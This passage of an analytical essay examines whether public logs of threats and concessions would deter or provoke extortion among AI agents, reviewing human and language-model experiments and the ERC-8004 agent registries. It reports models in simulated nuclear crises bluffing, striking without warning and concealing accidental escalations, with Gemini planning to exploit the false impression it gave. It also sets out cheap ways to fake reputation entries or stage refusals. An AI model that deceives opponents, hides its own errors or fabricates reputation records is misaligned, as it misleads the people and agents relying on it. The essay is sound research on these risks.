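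More frequent contact does not necessarily help either. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* models two sides dividing a resource while their bargaining strength changes. In the model, a greater chance of meeting again leads to worse outcomes, because the changes in strength make it harder for the sides to commit to a deal.

### Chain stores in the laboratory

Tingley and Walter tested how people act when they know that others will see what they did. They had Princeton students play a version of the chain-store game, in which a defender met four or eight entrants, one after another. Each entrant could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges. One defender in three was a committed type who earned more by fighting than by conceding. The rest earned 300 points if an entrant stayed away, 160 if they conceded and 70 if they fought.

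An ordinary defender therefore gave up 90 points by fighting and gained 140 for each later entrant it deterred. In theory, none of the first three entrants in the eight-entrant game should challenge, because even ordinary defenders would fight them. In the four-entrant game, about 36 percent of entrants should challenge in each round as long as the defender has never conceded.

More than 80 percent of the first entrants in the four-entrant game challenged, as did the vast majority in the eight-entrant game. Most ordinary defenders conceded to them. Defenders facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than defenders facing four, although facing more entrants should have made them tougher at the start.

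After that, entrants who could see that a defender had conceded were significantly more likely to challenge it. Those who faced a defender that had never conceded challenged less and less, and from the third entrant on, many stayed away. Ordinary defenders fought much more in the middle rounds than in a follow-up experiment with a single entrant and no later rounds, where they chose to fight only 8 percent of the time. Few of them wanted to fight for its own sake, so the prospect of later entrants must account for most of the difference.

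With practice, defenders got better at fighting early, although after four repetitions about half of those in the eight-entrant game still conceded to the first entrant. Early entrants hardly changed their behavior. Some defenders also fought for too long, continuing until the second-to-last round, when a reputation for fighting had little further use. An earlier experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) with the same payoffs and eight entrants had similar results, with half of the inexperienced ordinary defenders who had not yet conceded fighting in the second-to-last round.

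Tingley and Walter found large differences between the people behind these averages. Some ordinary defenders nearly always conceded, and a few explained afterwards that 160 points was more than 70, without considering later entrants. Others nearly always fought, perhaps because they disliked looking weak. Entrants may have had their own motives too. An entrant who stayed away earned 95 points while the defender earned 300, and some complained that the game was unfair.

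In Kreps and Wilson's model, the first 94 of 100 extorters never make a threat. Among people, deterrence appeared only after a round or two of challenges that should not happen under the theory, because people needed to see some fights first. In a market that new agents keep joining, some targets would always be in those early rounds.

### Does aggression deter an opponent that can arm itself?

Aggression tends to deter people in experiments, but outside them aggressive people are more often victims of violence. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize thought this might be because people outside the laboratory can change their ability to fight. Someone who loses an argument can leave and come back with a gun, whereas the defender in a chain-store game has a fixed ability to fight.

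The researchers ran two experiments and analysed the choices of 109 and 83 students. In each of 35 rounds, a student and a partner (in fact a computer program) competed for 50 points, and each could challenge or defer. If both challenged, the winner took the 50 points and the loser lost 100. If both deferred, each got 15. Students could pay to arm themselves, which raised their chance of winning a fight. They could see whether their current partner had challenged them the last time they met, and how often it had armed itself in its last five rounds against others.

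| Price of arming | Challenged a partner that had challenged them | Challenged a partner that had deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 75 points (first experiment) | 46% | 58% |
| 25 points (first experiment) | 70% | 73% |
| 25 points (second experiment) | 55% | 60% |
| 10 points (second experiment) | 70% | 85% |

A partner's record of aggression deterred students when arming was expensive. At the middle price, the difference in how students treated aggressive and deferential partners was not statistically significant. At the lowest price the gap widened again, mainly because students became much more willing to attack partners that had deferred. Benard and colleagues had expected a low price to provoke retaliation, but students never challenged aggressive partners more than deferential ones.

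Deterrence was still far weaker than the payoffs would justify. Suppose a partner that challenged last time will do so again. If neither side is armed, a student who challenges has an even chance of winning and loses 25 points on average, while one who defers loses nothing. The only way to come out ahead is to give up 10 points to arm against a partner that hasn't armed, and that gains just 2.5 points. Yet students challenged aggressive partners about half the time or more.

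A visible history of arming reduced challenges, and the price of arming did not significantly change this effect. This history is the part of the design closest to a shared log, because it showed how partners had behaved towards other people. But it recorded how prepared a partner was to fight, not whether the partner had given in.

### Threats, concessions, fights and harm

*Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* reports an experiment by Szekely and Gambetta in which all four outcomes can be counted. In Bologna, 194 men played a game that imitates a prison, where an established inmate can demand a newcomer's belongings. The inmate starts with 3 units and the newcomer with 10. If the newcomer yields, they swap amounts. If he resists, both hold a painful sitting position against a wall, and whoever lasts longer gets 6 units while the other gets nothing.

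Some inmates knew nothing about the newcomer. Others saw a grade for how long he had held the same position when he knew the result would count. A third group saw that grade and a less reliable one from an earlier attempt, made before he knew about the game. Szekely and Gambetta then used the participants' choices to simulate thousands of random pairings. The last row below is the average number of units lost, given that a fight destroys 7 of the 13 units and a concession destroys none.

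| | No information | One grade | Both grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Threats conceded to | 29% | 42% | 41% |
| Threats that led to a fight | 50% | 37% | 34% |
| Average loss per pair | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Among inmates, knowing each other's record barely changed the number of threats but cut fights by about a third. Most of the avoided fights were replaced by concessions. Inmates learned both whom to leave alone and whom to pick on, and 88 percent of the newcomers had received one of the two lower grades on the attempt that counted. Total losses fell, but more of the weaker men lost their belongings without a fight.

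Fights fell in the wall-sitting contest but rose in the chain-store games because participants saw different information. The contest's endurance grades showed who would probably win, and each participant's choice to yield or resist affected only the current encounter. Tingley and Walter's entrants saw earlier choices, so a defender could improve its record by fighting. Szekely and Gambetta note that in Stephen Benard's earlier experiments, reputation systems consistently made people more aggressive, because participants tried to build reputations that would deter or intimidate others. A log of standoffs also records choices, so in this respect it resembles the chain-store games more than the wall-sitting contest.

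In most of the human evidence, visible concessions attract more threats and a record of resistance deters some. The evidence does not show that shared records reduce the total number of threats, because an increase in threats against those known to yield can offset the decrease against those known to resist.

The effect on concessions is harder to judge. The dispute data show which states faced a new challenge, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did not test whether targets then gave in more or less often. The China survey suggests that targets yield more readily to a challenger with a record of stopping.

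The evidence that concern for reputation leads people to carry out more threats comes from the Southern presidents and from defenders who fought far more when later entrants were watching. Nobody has compared total harm for states with and without a record. Szekely and Gambetta's result counts harm only in money and leaves out the pain of the contest.

The data on states also do not settle whether challengers respond to a country's record or to its strength at the time. A country with a weakening army may yield this year and face a challenge next year even if no challenger looks at its record. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for a yearly index of national capabilities, and one of their tests removes lasting differences between pairs of countries. Neither would account for an army that is busy elsewhere or a government about to fall. Bystanders could notice such weaknesses themselves, so their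 greater readiness to challenge does not prove that they learned anything from the concession. Victories are also ambiguous, because winning a war shows strength as well as resolve.

To separate the two, a researcher would need to compare states of equal strength that had all yielded, some publicly and some secretly. Such cases are rare in history, but the operator of a marketplace for AI agents could create the comparison by hiding a random half of the entries in its log.

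## How do AI agents respond to threats and to an opponent's past conduct?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives AI agents a public log of one another's threats and concessions. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Inter-Agent Influence* that they knew of no earlier study specifically of coercion between AI agents. In their own negotiation tests, breakdowns in talks cancelled out most of what agents gained by making threats.

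The other evidence is indirect. Researchers have put language models, the systems behind most current AI agents, into simulated wars, one-off games of chicken, and games in which either side can attack first. In some of these, the models knew something about their opponent's past actions, but they never saw how the opponent had treated anyone else.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

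Both sides move at the same time. On each turn, a model assesses its opponent and predicts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action and separately chooses its actual one. The two can differ, so a model can bluff or attack without warning. The 30 options range from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game.

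Each model can see what its opponent announced and did over the last five turns. Older entries disappear unless the opponent went far beyond its announcement and took nuclear action. Those entries can stay for ten turns or more, losing about 15 percent of their weight each turn. The models therefore have a small log of each other's conduct in which surprise attacks stay visible much longer than empty threats, although an extorter would most want to hide its empty threats.

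The models made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent) and stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 208.

De-escalating here only means taking a milder action than before, such as moving from nuclear threats to conventional attacks, so it isn't necessarily a concession. Even if every de-escalation were a concession, targets would be resisting 73 percent of threats. In the running example, threats stop being worthwhile once targets resist half of them. Eight of the 30 options involve giving ground, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

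Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance. The 73 percent figure doesn't quite show this, because it includes opponents that carried on as before. There is also no matching figure for turns without a threat, so opponents might have de-escalated just as often if nobody had threatened them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the result mostly reflects how opponents reacted to one model, which often failed to act on its threats.

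### Did a better record make threats more effective?

Claude made only 34 conditional threats, but its actions matched them more closely. If opponents had used this record, they should have de-escalated more often when Claude threatened them. They treated Claude's threats as more serious in their written assessments, but de-escalated about as often, after 29 percent of Claude's threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's. With so few threats from Claude, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

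The nuclear turns provide some support for deterrence. Opponents de-escalated after about a quarter of all nuclear-level actions, which include threats and shows of force as well as strikes. Payne reports that in the few cases where deterrence worked, the threatening side had already shown it would follow through.

A reputation for restraint seems to have had a clearer effect. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restrained actions and then took them. Its opponents believed it and kept pushing, and it lost all four of these games against other models. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 was undermining its own threats by repeatedly de-escalating. The losses alone don't prove that reputation was to blame, because the side that escalates less loses territory under the scoring rules, regardless of what its opponent believes. But the opponents' reasoning shows that they noticed GPT-5.2's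 restraint and took it into account in their plans.

That reasoning failed when the games had a deadline. In those games, GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive and won six out of eight. In one 12-turn game, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 and saw GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright. Gemini also misjudged GPT-5.2 just before losing two other games. In one, it had noted that the apparent bluffs might be cover for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would not launch one.

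In a marketplace, an agent might likewise yield to small demands for months and then refuse one just before its operator's contract expires. An extorter that relied on the agent's record of yielding would then face a conflict it hadn't expected.

Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but its more serious actions usually went further than it had announced. Opponents could see this pattern in the five-turn history, but Payne found that they did not adapt to it. So giving agents a log does not guarantee that they will draw the right conclusions from it.

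Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides speeds up conflict, because each side believes the other's threats and escalates instead of backing down. This would be important evidence for the escalation camp, but it rests on the three games in which a model played itself:

- **Claude against Claude:** Each side found the other highly credible. They used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7.
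- **GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2:** Credibility was high here too, but neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran the full 40 turns.
- **Gemini against Gemini:** Credibility was low, yet this pair crossed the nuclear threshold first, on turn 1, and finished in nine turns.

The two pairs with high credibility therefore behaved in opposite ways. Claude expected aggression from its copy, while GPT-5.2 expected restraint, and this difference seems to have mattered more than how credible the models were.

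Accidents could also make a log misleading. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning out more extreme than the model had chosen. This happened on 46 turns. Only the model responsible knew it was an accident, and none told its opponent, even though the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Opponents took the accidents as deliberate. After one of its own accidents, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was. If agents in a marketplace did the same, the log would record some malfunctions as signs of resolve, and the agents that benefited would have no reason to correct it.

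### How much came from the instructions?

When Claude played against itself, it justified a large nuclear escalation by saying that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". This is almost exactly the escalation camp's argument that an agent will refuse to back down because others are watching.

But the game had no other rivals, and Claude's instructions had included a warning that backing down would set off challenges around the world. Four of Payne's seven scenarios contain a similar warning. The models showed a concern for reputation when their instructions supplied one, so it remains open whether they would develop it from reading a log alone.

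No agent made a concession in the other three scenarios either, but there the agents had other reasons to fight. In one, the side with less territory at the deadline lost everything, and in the other two, defeat meant annihilation or the overthrow of the government.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. A nuclear strike wore down both sides' forces, but it won territory for the side that escalated further. The equivalent in the extortion game would be an extorter that loses very little, or even profits, by carrying out its threat, and such an extorter is hard to deter. A purchasing agent that starts a ruinous bidding war, by contrast, has to pay for it.

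Even without these problems, 21 two-player games would be a small basis for predictions about a market. Newer models have replaced all three, and a commercial agent would not normally act as the head of a nuclear state.

### Attacking before there is a record

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game and many more runs. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the other holds back, second best if both hold back, third best if both attack, and worst if it holds back while the other attacks. The game lasts at most ten rounds, but the agents don't normally know that.

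The agents were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Chupilkin compared this basic version with three variations and ran 80 games of each. In the table, the share of agents that attacked is calculated from the number of attackers in each game.

| | Games that ended in an attack | Agents that attacked | Attacks that came in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 65% | 49% | 51 of 52 |
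| Three agents | 81% | 62% | 59 of 65 |
| Agents know there are ten rounds | 100% | 83% | 60 of 80 |
| Agents can post public messages | 42.5% | 26% | 33 of 34 |

Nearly all the attacks in the basic game came in the first round, before either agent had any past conduct to respond to. Of the 29 games that got through the first round, only one later ended in an attack. Past restraint may have encouraged more restraint, but agents that hold back in the first round are probably also more peaceful to begin with. Because an attack ends the game, no agent faced an opponent that had attacked before.

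Adding a third agent made conflict more common partly because more agents could start it. But each agent also became more likely to attack, with the probability rising from 49 to 62 percent. In their reasoning, the agents gave more weight to the danger that another agent would strike first. Most marketplaces have far more than three agents, although an agent there can often walk away from a dangerous opponent.

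When the agents knew that the tenth round was the last, every game ended in an attack, including those played by Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game. Many of the agents reasoned backwards from the final round, as Selten's extorters do in the chain-store game. People behaved differently in Tingley and Walter's experiment, where many defenders fought early entrants once they had some practice. If AI targets reason backwards more strictly than people do, a log would not help them much when everyone knows which encounter is the last. An operator could avoid some of this problem by not announcing when a market or an agent will shut down.

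The version with public messages is the closest to a shared log. Both agents could post a message each round and read all earlier messages before their next move. Some used the messages to promise restraint, and GPT-5 proposed a rule that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance. The share of games ending in an attack fell from 65 to 42.5 percent.

The agents must have been responding to the prospect of communicating, or perhaps just to a prompt that mentioned it. Reading the messages can hardly explain that drop, because agents could see a message only from the following round onwards and had nothing to read when they made their first move. The number of games with a first-round attack still fell from 51 to 33, while each version had one later attack.

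A log might change how agents behave as soon as an operator announces it, before it has any entries. In Chupilkin's game, agents became more peaceful because two that trusted each other could keep getting a good result. With a log of standoffs, an agent might instead want its first entry to show that it refused to yield.

### Giving way in chicken

Models look much more cautious in Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. This study tests whether models cooperate more when they are told how similar the other agent's decision-making is to their own. One of its games is chicken, with these payoffs:

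- If both drivers give way, each gets 0.
- If one goes straight and the other gives way, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1.
- If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10.

In equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10 percent of the time, so one meeting in 100 ends in a crash. Without information about similarity, most of the five models tested chose to give way 90 percent of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy. When given a similarity score above zero, most always gave way. One exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave way 70 to 90 percent of the time when the score was below 80 percent.

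Each game was a single meeting with no history, so nobody could gain a reputation by going straight. Suppose a log made wins visible and later opponents more careful, so that going straight past a driver who gives way was worth 2 instead of 1. In the new equilibrium, drivers would go straight only 18 percent of the time, but about 3 percent of meetings would end in a crash, more than three times the rate without the log.

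Two models became more aggressive when the score was zero. Gemma, one of Google's open models, always went straight, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 30 percent of the time. They reasoned that a completely different driver would do the opposite of whatever they did, so they could go straight without risking a crash. A similarity score is weak evidence for that. An agent that learned from a log that its opponent always gives way would have a much better reason to go straight, and would be acting like one of Johnstone's eavesdroppers.

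Kundu and colleagues also found that some models respond to uninformative scores in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at higher similarity scores even when the prompt said the scores came from comparing random coin tosses. Only two of the five models mostly recognized these scores as noise. If agents read a log of standoffs the same way, they could act on entries that reveal nothing about their opponent.

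### Why the results point in different directions

The models never conceded in the nuclear crises, attacked in most of the basic attack games, and usually gave way in games of chicken. Much of this difference probably comes from which moves each game penalizes.

| | What an agent most needs to avoid | What it knows about its opponent's past | What models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crisis | Falling five points behind | Its last five turns, and some older surprises | Never conceded |
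| Attack or do nothing | Holding back while the other attacks | That it has not attacked yet | Attacked in 65% of basic games |
| Chicken | A crash | Nothing | Mostly gave way |

Giving way is the safe choice in chicken because it risks a loss of at most 1, while attacking is the safe choice in Chupilkin's game because it rules out the worst outcome. GPT-5 gave this reason for attacking in the first round. Neither game's results show that the models are peaceful or aggressive in general.

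Closely related models behaved very differently in Chupilkin's and Payne's studies. Sonnet was the most peaceful of Chupilkin's four models, but Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's simulation. GPT-5 was the most aggressive of Chupilkin's models, attacking in 96 percent of its games across all versions, while the closely related GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's open-ended crises that its opponents took advantage of it. The model versions were not identical, but the reversal is large enough that an operator should not assume an agent that is peaceful in one kind of standoff will be peaceful in another.

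A target of extortion faces payoffs closest to those in the game of chicken, because yielding loses less than resisting a threat that the extorter will carry out. Models that can work out the equilibrium in chicken would probably yield to a single believable threat made in private. A shared log makes yielding more harmful because it attracts future extorters. Of these experiments, only Payne's gave models a comparable reason to worry about onlookers, and those models never conceded.

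That comparison suggests that a log could make AI targets less likely to give in to threats, but the evidence is weak because the two games differ in almost every other way. A proper test would keep the payoffs and models the same and change only whether later opponents can see how a standoff ended.

### Making threats harmless to carry out

If a log makes targets resist more often, operators could try to reduce the harm when extorters carry out their threats. One proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about.

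In the earlier example, where Alice threatens to pay for negative advertising, Bob could make his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She loses the same amount if she goes through with it, and she is just as likely to get what she wants. But if Bob's agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

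Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this leaves Alice with no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original kind of threat.

Surrogate goals could greatly reduce harm. In the running example, the total harm from carrying out a threat falls from 4 to 1, because only the extorter loses anything. In the earlier invented market where the log made targets more resistant and extorters still made 70 threats, total harm was 154. If every threat had been aimed at a surrogate goal and everyone had behaved the same way, total harm would have been 70, less than in any other version of that market. The targets would still have made 42 concessions, though, because a surrogate goal doesn't make extortion less profitable.

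Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a policy. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate steps, in which the model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-step method also changed the model's other behaviour least.

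The experiment is weak evidence of how often models normally give in. In early trials, some models seemed never to yield, which would have made the test meaningless, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to get more varied responses. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, at about the same rate as to real ones, and the researchers had to add instructions against this too. The models were also old ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The trials do show how much a target's willingness to yield can depend on the wording of its instructions. An agent that yields to pointless threats would soon have a record that attracts extorters.

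Surrogate goals work only if extorters believe in them, and Bob has a reason to cheat. Burning money does him no harm, so he would gain by secretly telling his agent to refuse every surrogate threat. Extorters that suspected this would go back to threatening his business. A shared log could help if it recorded what each extorter had threatened to do, because readers could then check whether Bob's agent yields to both kinds of threat equally often. They would need many entries to be sure.

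## Can a log of past standoffs tell how an AI agent will act next?

The arguments for deterrence and escalation both depend on a log's entries being true and describing the agent a reader is about to meet. The contents of existing public registries of AI agents suggest that we can't rely on either condition.

### What the existing registries store

The closest thing in use is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for publishing information about AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its registries went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that owners had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October.

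Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe the three registries in the standard:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file in which its owner describes what it does. The owner can transfer this identity to somebody else.
- The Reputation Registry holds feedback from clients. Each entry contains a number and up to two tags that say what the number measures, such as quality or response time. A client can withdraw an entry, but it stays visible.
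- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on any of the three blockchains by May 2026.

Clients rate how well an agent did a job. No field records whether anyone threatened the agent or how it responded. The tags are free text, though, so a marketplace could start using "resisted" and "yielded" at any time. Those entries would follow the same rules as current feedback, so the reliability of current feedback is a reasonable guide to how far readers could trust them.

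### How much of the feedback is real?

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Entries with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from suspect reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
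| Rated agents left with no feedback once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The standard makes evidence optional, so an entry without it may still be genuine. The researchers therefore also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment in the digital currency that agents there commonly use, and about 94 percent had not. They flagged reviewers as suspect when the first money in their accounts came from the same source, which suggests coordination but does not prove it.

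Scores are easy to manipulate because any account except those of the agent's owner and operators can leave feedback for the price of a network fee. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

According to the standard, fake accounts can inflate ratings. Its designers expected other services to work out which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

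### Staging a standoff

An owner could fake an agent's reputation for resolve by opening a second account, using it to threaten the agent, and logging the agent's refusal. In the model with 100 extorters, a target needed six real refusals to look committed, and it lost 3 each time. Six staged refusals would cost between 2 and 33 cents at the fees in the table. Extorters could fake a history of carrying out threats in the same way.

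Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each entry to a verifiable event, such as a completed payment. This works better for concessions than for refusals, because a target that yields usually hands something over, while a refusal leaves no trace unless the extorter then does visible harm. If only proven entries were allowed, the log might contain many concessions and few refusals. Extorters could then use it to find targets likely to yield, but it would not protect those likely to refuse. Visible harm can also be faked, because an owner who controls both the extorter's and the target's accounts can offset a loss in one with a gain in the other.

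A competitor could also log a concession that never happened. The deployed version of ERC-8004 accepts feedback from almost anyone, and a false entry would cost less than a cent. An earlier draft accepted feedback only from clients the agent had authorized, but no target would authorize an extorter to record its concession. In Kreps and Wilson's model, one concession proves that a target is ordinary, so a false entry would cancel any number of real refusals.

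The parties can also settle privately and report nothing, whatever the rules on confidentiality. A record without concessions is therefore weak evidence that the agent has never made one.

### How false entries weaken a refusal

Bayes' rule shows how much faking a log can tolerate. Suppose again that one target in five is committed and that ordinary targets always yield. The log shows every real refusal, but a share *f* of ordinary targets also have a false one. The chance that a target with a logged refusal is committed is then:

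*0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8f)*

The middle column below gives the result for one entry. The other two columns are for a target with five refusals on file and no concessions. In one, each false entry is an independent mistake that turns a concession into a refusal. In the other, the same share of ordinary targets fake their whole record.

| Rate of false refusals (*f*) | One logged refusal | Five, independent mistakes | Five, deliberate fakes |
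|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 83% | Over 99% | 83% |
| 10% | 71% | Over 99% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% | Over 99% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 89% | 33% |
| 75% | 25% | 51% | 25% |

With the numbers from the running example, a single logged refusal deters an extorter only if fewer than a quarter of ordinary targets have a fake refusal in the log. If carrying out the threat lowers the extorter's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the limit falls to 2.5 percent.

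A longer record quickly corrects for honest mistakes but not for fraud, because an owner willing to fake one refusal can fake several. The registries seem to contain fraud, so their size is little reason to trust them.

False entries should also reduce the pressure to look tough. If a refusal barely changes what readers of the log believe, a target has little reason to accept extra losses by refusing, just as eavesdroppers' mistakes made fighting less worthwhile in the hawk-dove game. But this only works if agents know the log is unreliable. In Payne's nuclear crises, Claude refused to back down in front of rivals that did not exist. If targets trust a worthless log and extorters don't, targets will keep resisting to build a reputation that deters nobody, which is worse than having no log.

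Zhang and colleagues propose a system that limits what fake accounts can gain without identifying which accounts are fake. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the two parties. Suppose honest agents extend a total of 20 units of trust to accounts that a fraudster controls. The fraudster can create 10,000 more accounts that all vouch for one another, but honest agents still risk no more than 20 units at a time.

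A log could weight its entries by a similar measure, so that a refusal counted for little if nobody trusted the account that made the threat. Staged refusals would then count for almost nothing, but so would many real ones, because honest agents have no reason to trust an extorter.

### Dropping an identity that has yielded

In the chain-store models, once a target yields, every later extorter threatens it. If ten extorters remain, the target expects to lose another 20. A new identity that costs a few cents would let it start again with a newcomer's reputation.

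Readers of the log would eventually notice owners replacing their agents' identities and would trust newcomers less. Suppose 20 of 100 owners run committed agents and keep one identity each, while the other 80 go through ten identities each, yielding and then registering a new one. Only 20 of the 820 blank records that extorters encounter would belong to committed agents, or 2.4 percent, compared with 20 percent if every owner kept one identity. A committed newcomer would have to go through several standoffs before anyone believed it was committed. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a 2001 result by Friedman and Resnick that when new identities are free, no stable arrangement does better than one that puts newcomers at such a disadvantage.

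An established agent has more to lose than a new one by abandoning its identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep a good reputation or exploit it in one profitable betrayal and restart in a worse position. The agent stays honest if rebuilding its reputation is slow enough. A target with six real refusals on record is unlikely to give up that record to save 1 in a single standoff, so disposable identities should do the most damage among agents with short records.

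In the same model, a good reputation can tempt an agent to exploit its customers, because they give more business to an agent they trust and it can then take more from them. A supplier's agent with an excellent delivery record might win a repair firm's whole battery order, threaten to withhold the batteries unless the firm pays extra, and then reappear under another name.

Extorters could also make each threat from a new account to keep the threats off their main identity's record. But a new account has no history of carrying out threats, so targets have less reason to believe its threats.

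Requiring a deposit for each identity would make switching less attractive. In the example with ten extorters still to come, the deposit would have to be worth about 20 to cancel the gain from switching. Gatta and colleagues point out that a similar measure, a stake that an agent forfeits for misconduct, also makes honest business more expensive and can reduce how much effort an agent puts into its work.

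### When the agent behind the name changes

Hu and colleagues argue that registries such as ERC-8004 track the wrong thing, because each entry belongs to a blockchain account. The agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and memory, and its owner can replace any of these without changing the account. They conclude that reputation cannot work for such agents and that marketplaces should instead monitor and restrict what agents do.

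Part of their argument is that an agent does not feel the loss of a reputation and may not remember it. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes an extreme case. In June 2026, thousands of agents found a public wiki they could edit and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, and the agents built their names from pieces of the names they could see. A log that relied on such names would soon mix up different agents.

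Poor memory matters less in the extortion game than Hu and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The firm that owns the agent bears the losses from its concessions, and can remember them and rewrite the agent's instructions. An agent that cannot learn from punishment may even be easier to predict. For example, an agent instructed to refuse every threat is a committed type as long as nobody changes its instructions.

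Undisclosed changes are a harder problem, because they make old entries unreliable. Suppose a target has always refused, but each month there is a 10 percent chance that an update replaces its policy with a random one from a market where 20 percent of agents refuse. After a year without new entries, there is a 28 percent chance that it still has its original policy and about a 43 percent chance that it will refuse the next threat. The record stops deterring extorters after ten months, or after five if the monthly chance of replacement is 20 percent. A target that deters well also receives few threats, so its record is rarely updated.

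Hu and colleagues discuss cryptographically tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. If a log of standoffs worked this way, the owner of a target that had just yielded could change one line of its instructions and start with a clean record. Keeping the old entries and marking the date of each change would prevent this, but readers would have to guess how much each change mattered. Hu and colleagues list a version of this question as open.

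The log could instead follow the owner. In the data on states, reputations seemed to belong to countries and survive a change of leader, and firms might be similar. A bad record would also be harder to escape, because a few owners hold many agents. Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that 394 accounts owned the first 10,000 agents. But 1,816 of those agents changed owners within about two weeks, and the account that holds an identity does not always run the agent. Xiong and colleagues describe one platform on Base that received 6,975 identities and transferred all but 66 of them.

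Even an agent that never changes may act differently when more is at stake. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that if stakes rise over time, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A commenter replies that this problem partly corrects itself, because if readers stop treating good conduct in small matters as evidence, fewer agents will fake it and it will become better evidence again. GPT-5.2's sudden aggression near its deadlines in Payne's games suggests that readers should still be careful about relying on such evidence.

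### Copies that share a reputation

Many firms' products run on the same few models. If one copy of a model yields in a standoff, readers of the log may lower their opinion of all the other copies.

Suppose extorters who read the log target agents only when they think the chance that those agents always refuse is below one half. They put that chance at 60 percent for agents built on a certain model, so they leave them alone. Then one firm's agent yields. If the extorters are sure that all copies of the model share a policy, their estimate for the other copies falls to zero. If they think there is an even chance that the concession came only from that firm's own instructions, it falls to 30 percent. In both cases, a single log entry exposes every firm that uses the model to extortion.

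The economist Jean Tirole studied a human version of this problem in his 1996 theory of collective reputations. Outsiders see each member's past conduct only imperfectly, so they judge members partly by their group. Someone who joins a distrusted group gains little by behaving well, and the group's bad reputation can outlast the people who caused it. Similarly, a firm that adopts a model known for yielding could have little reason to accept the losses from refusing, because readers of the log will discount its refusals.

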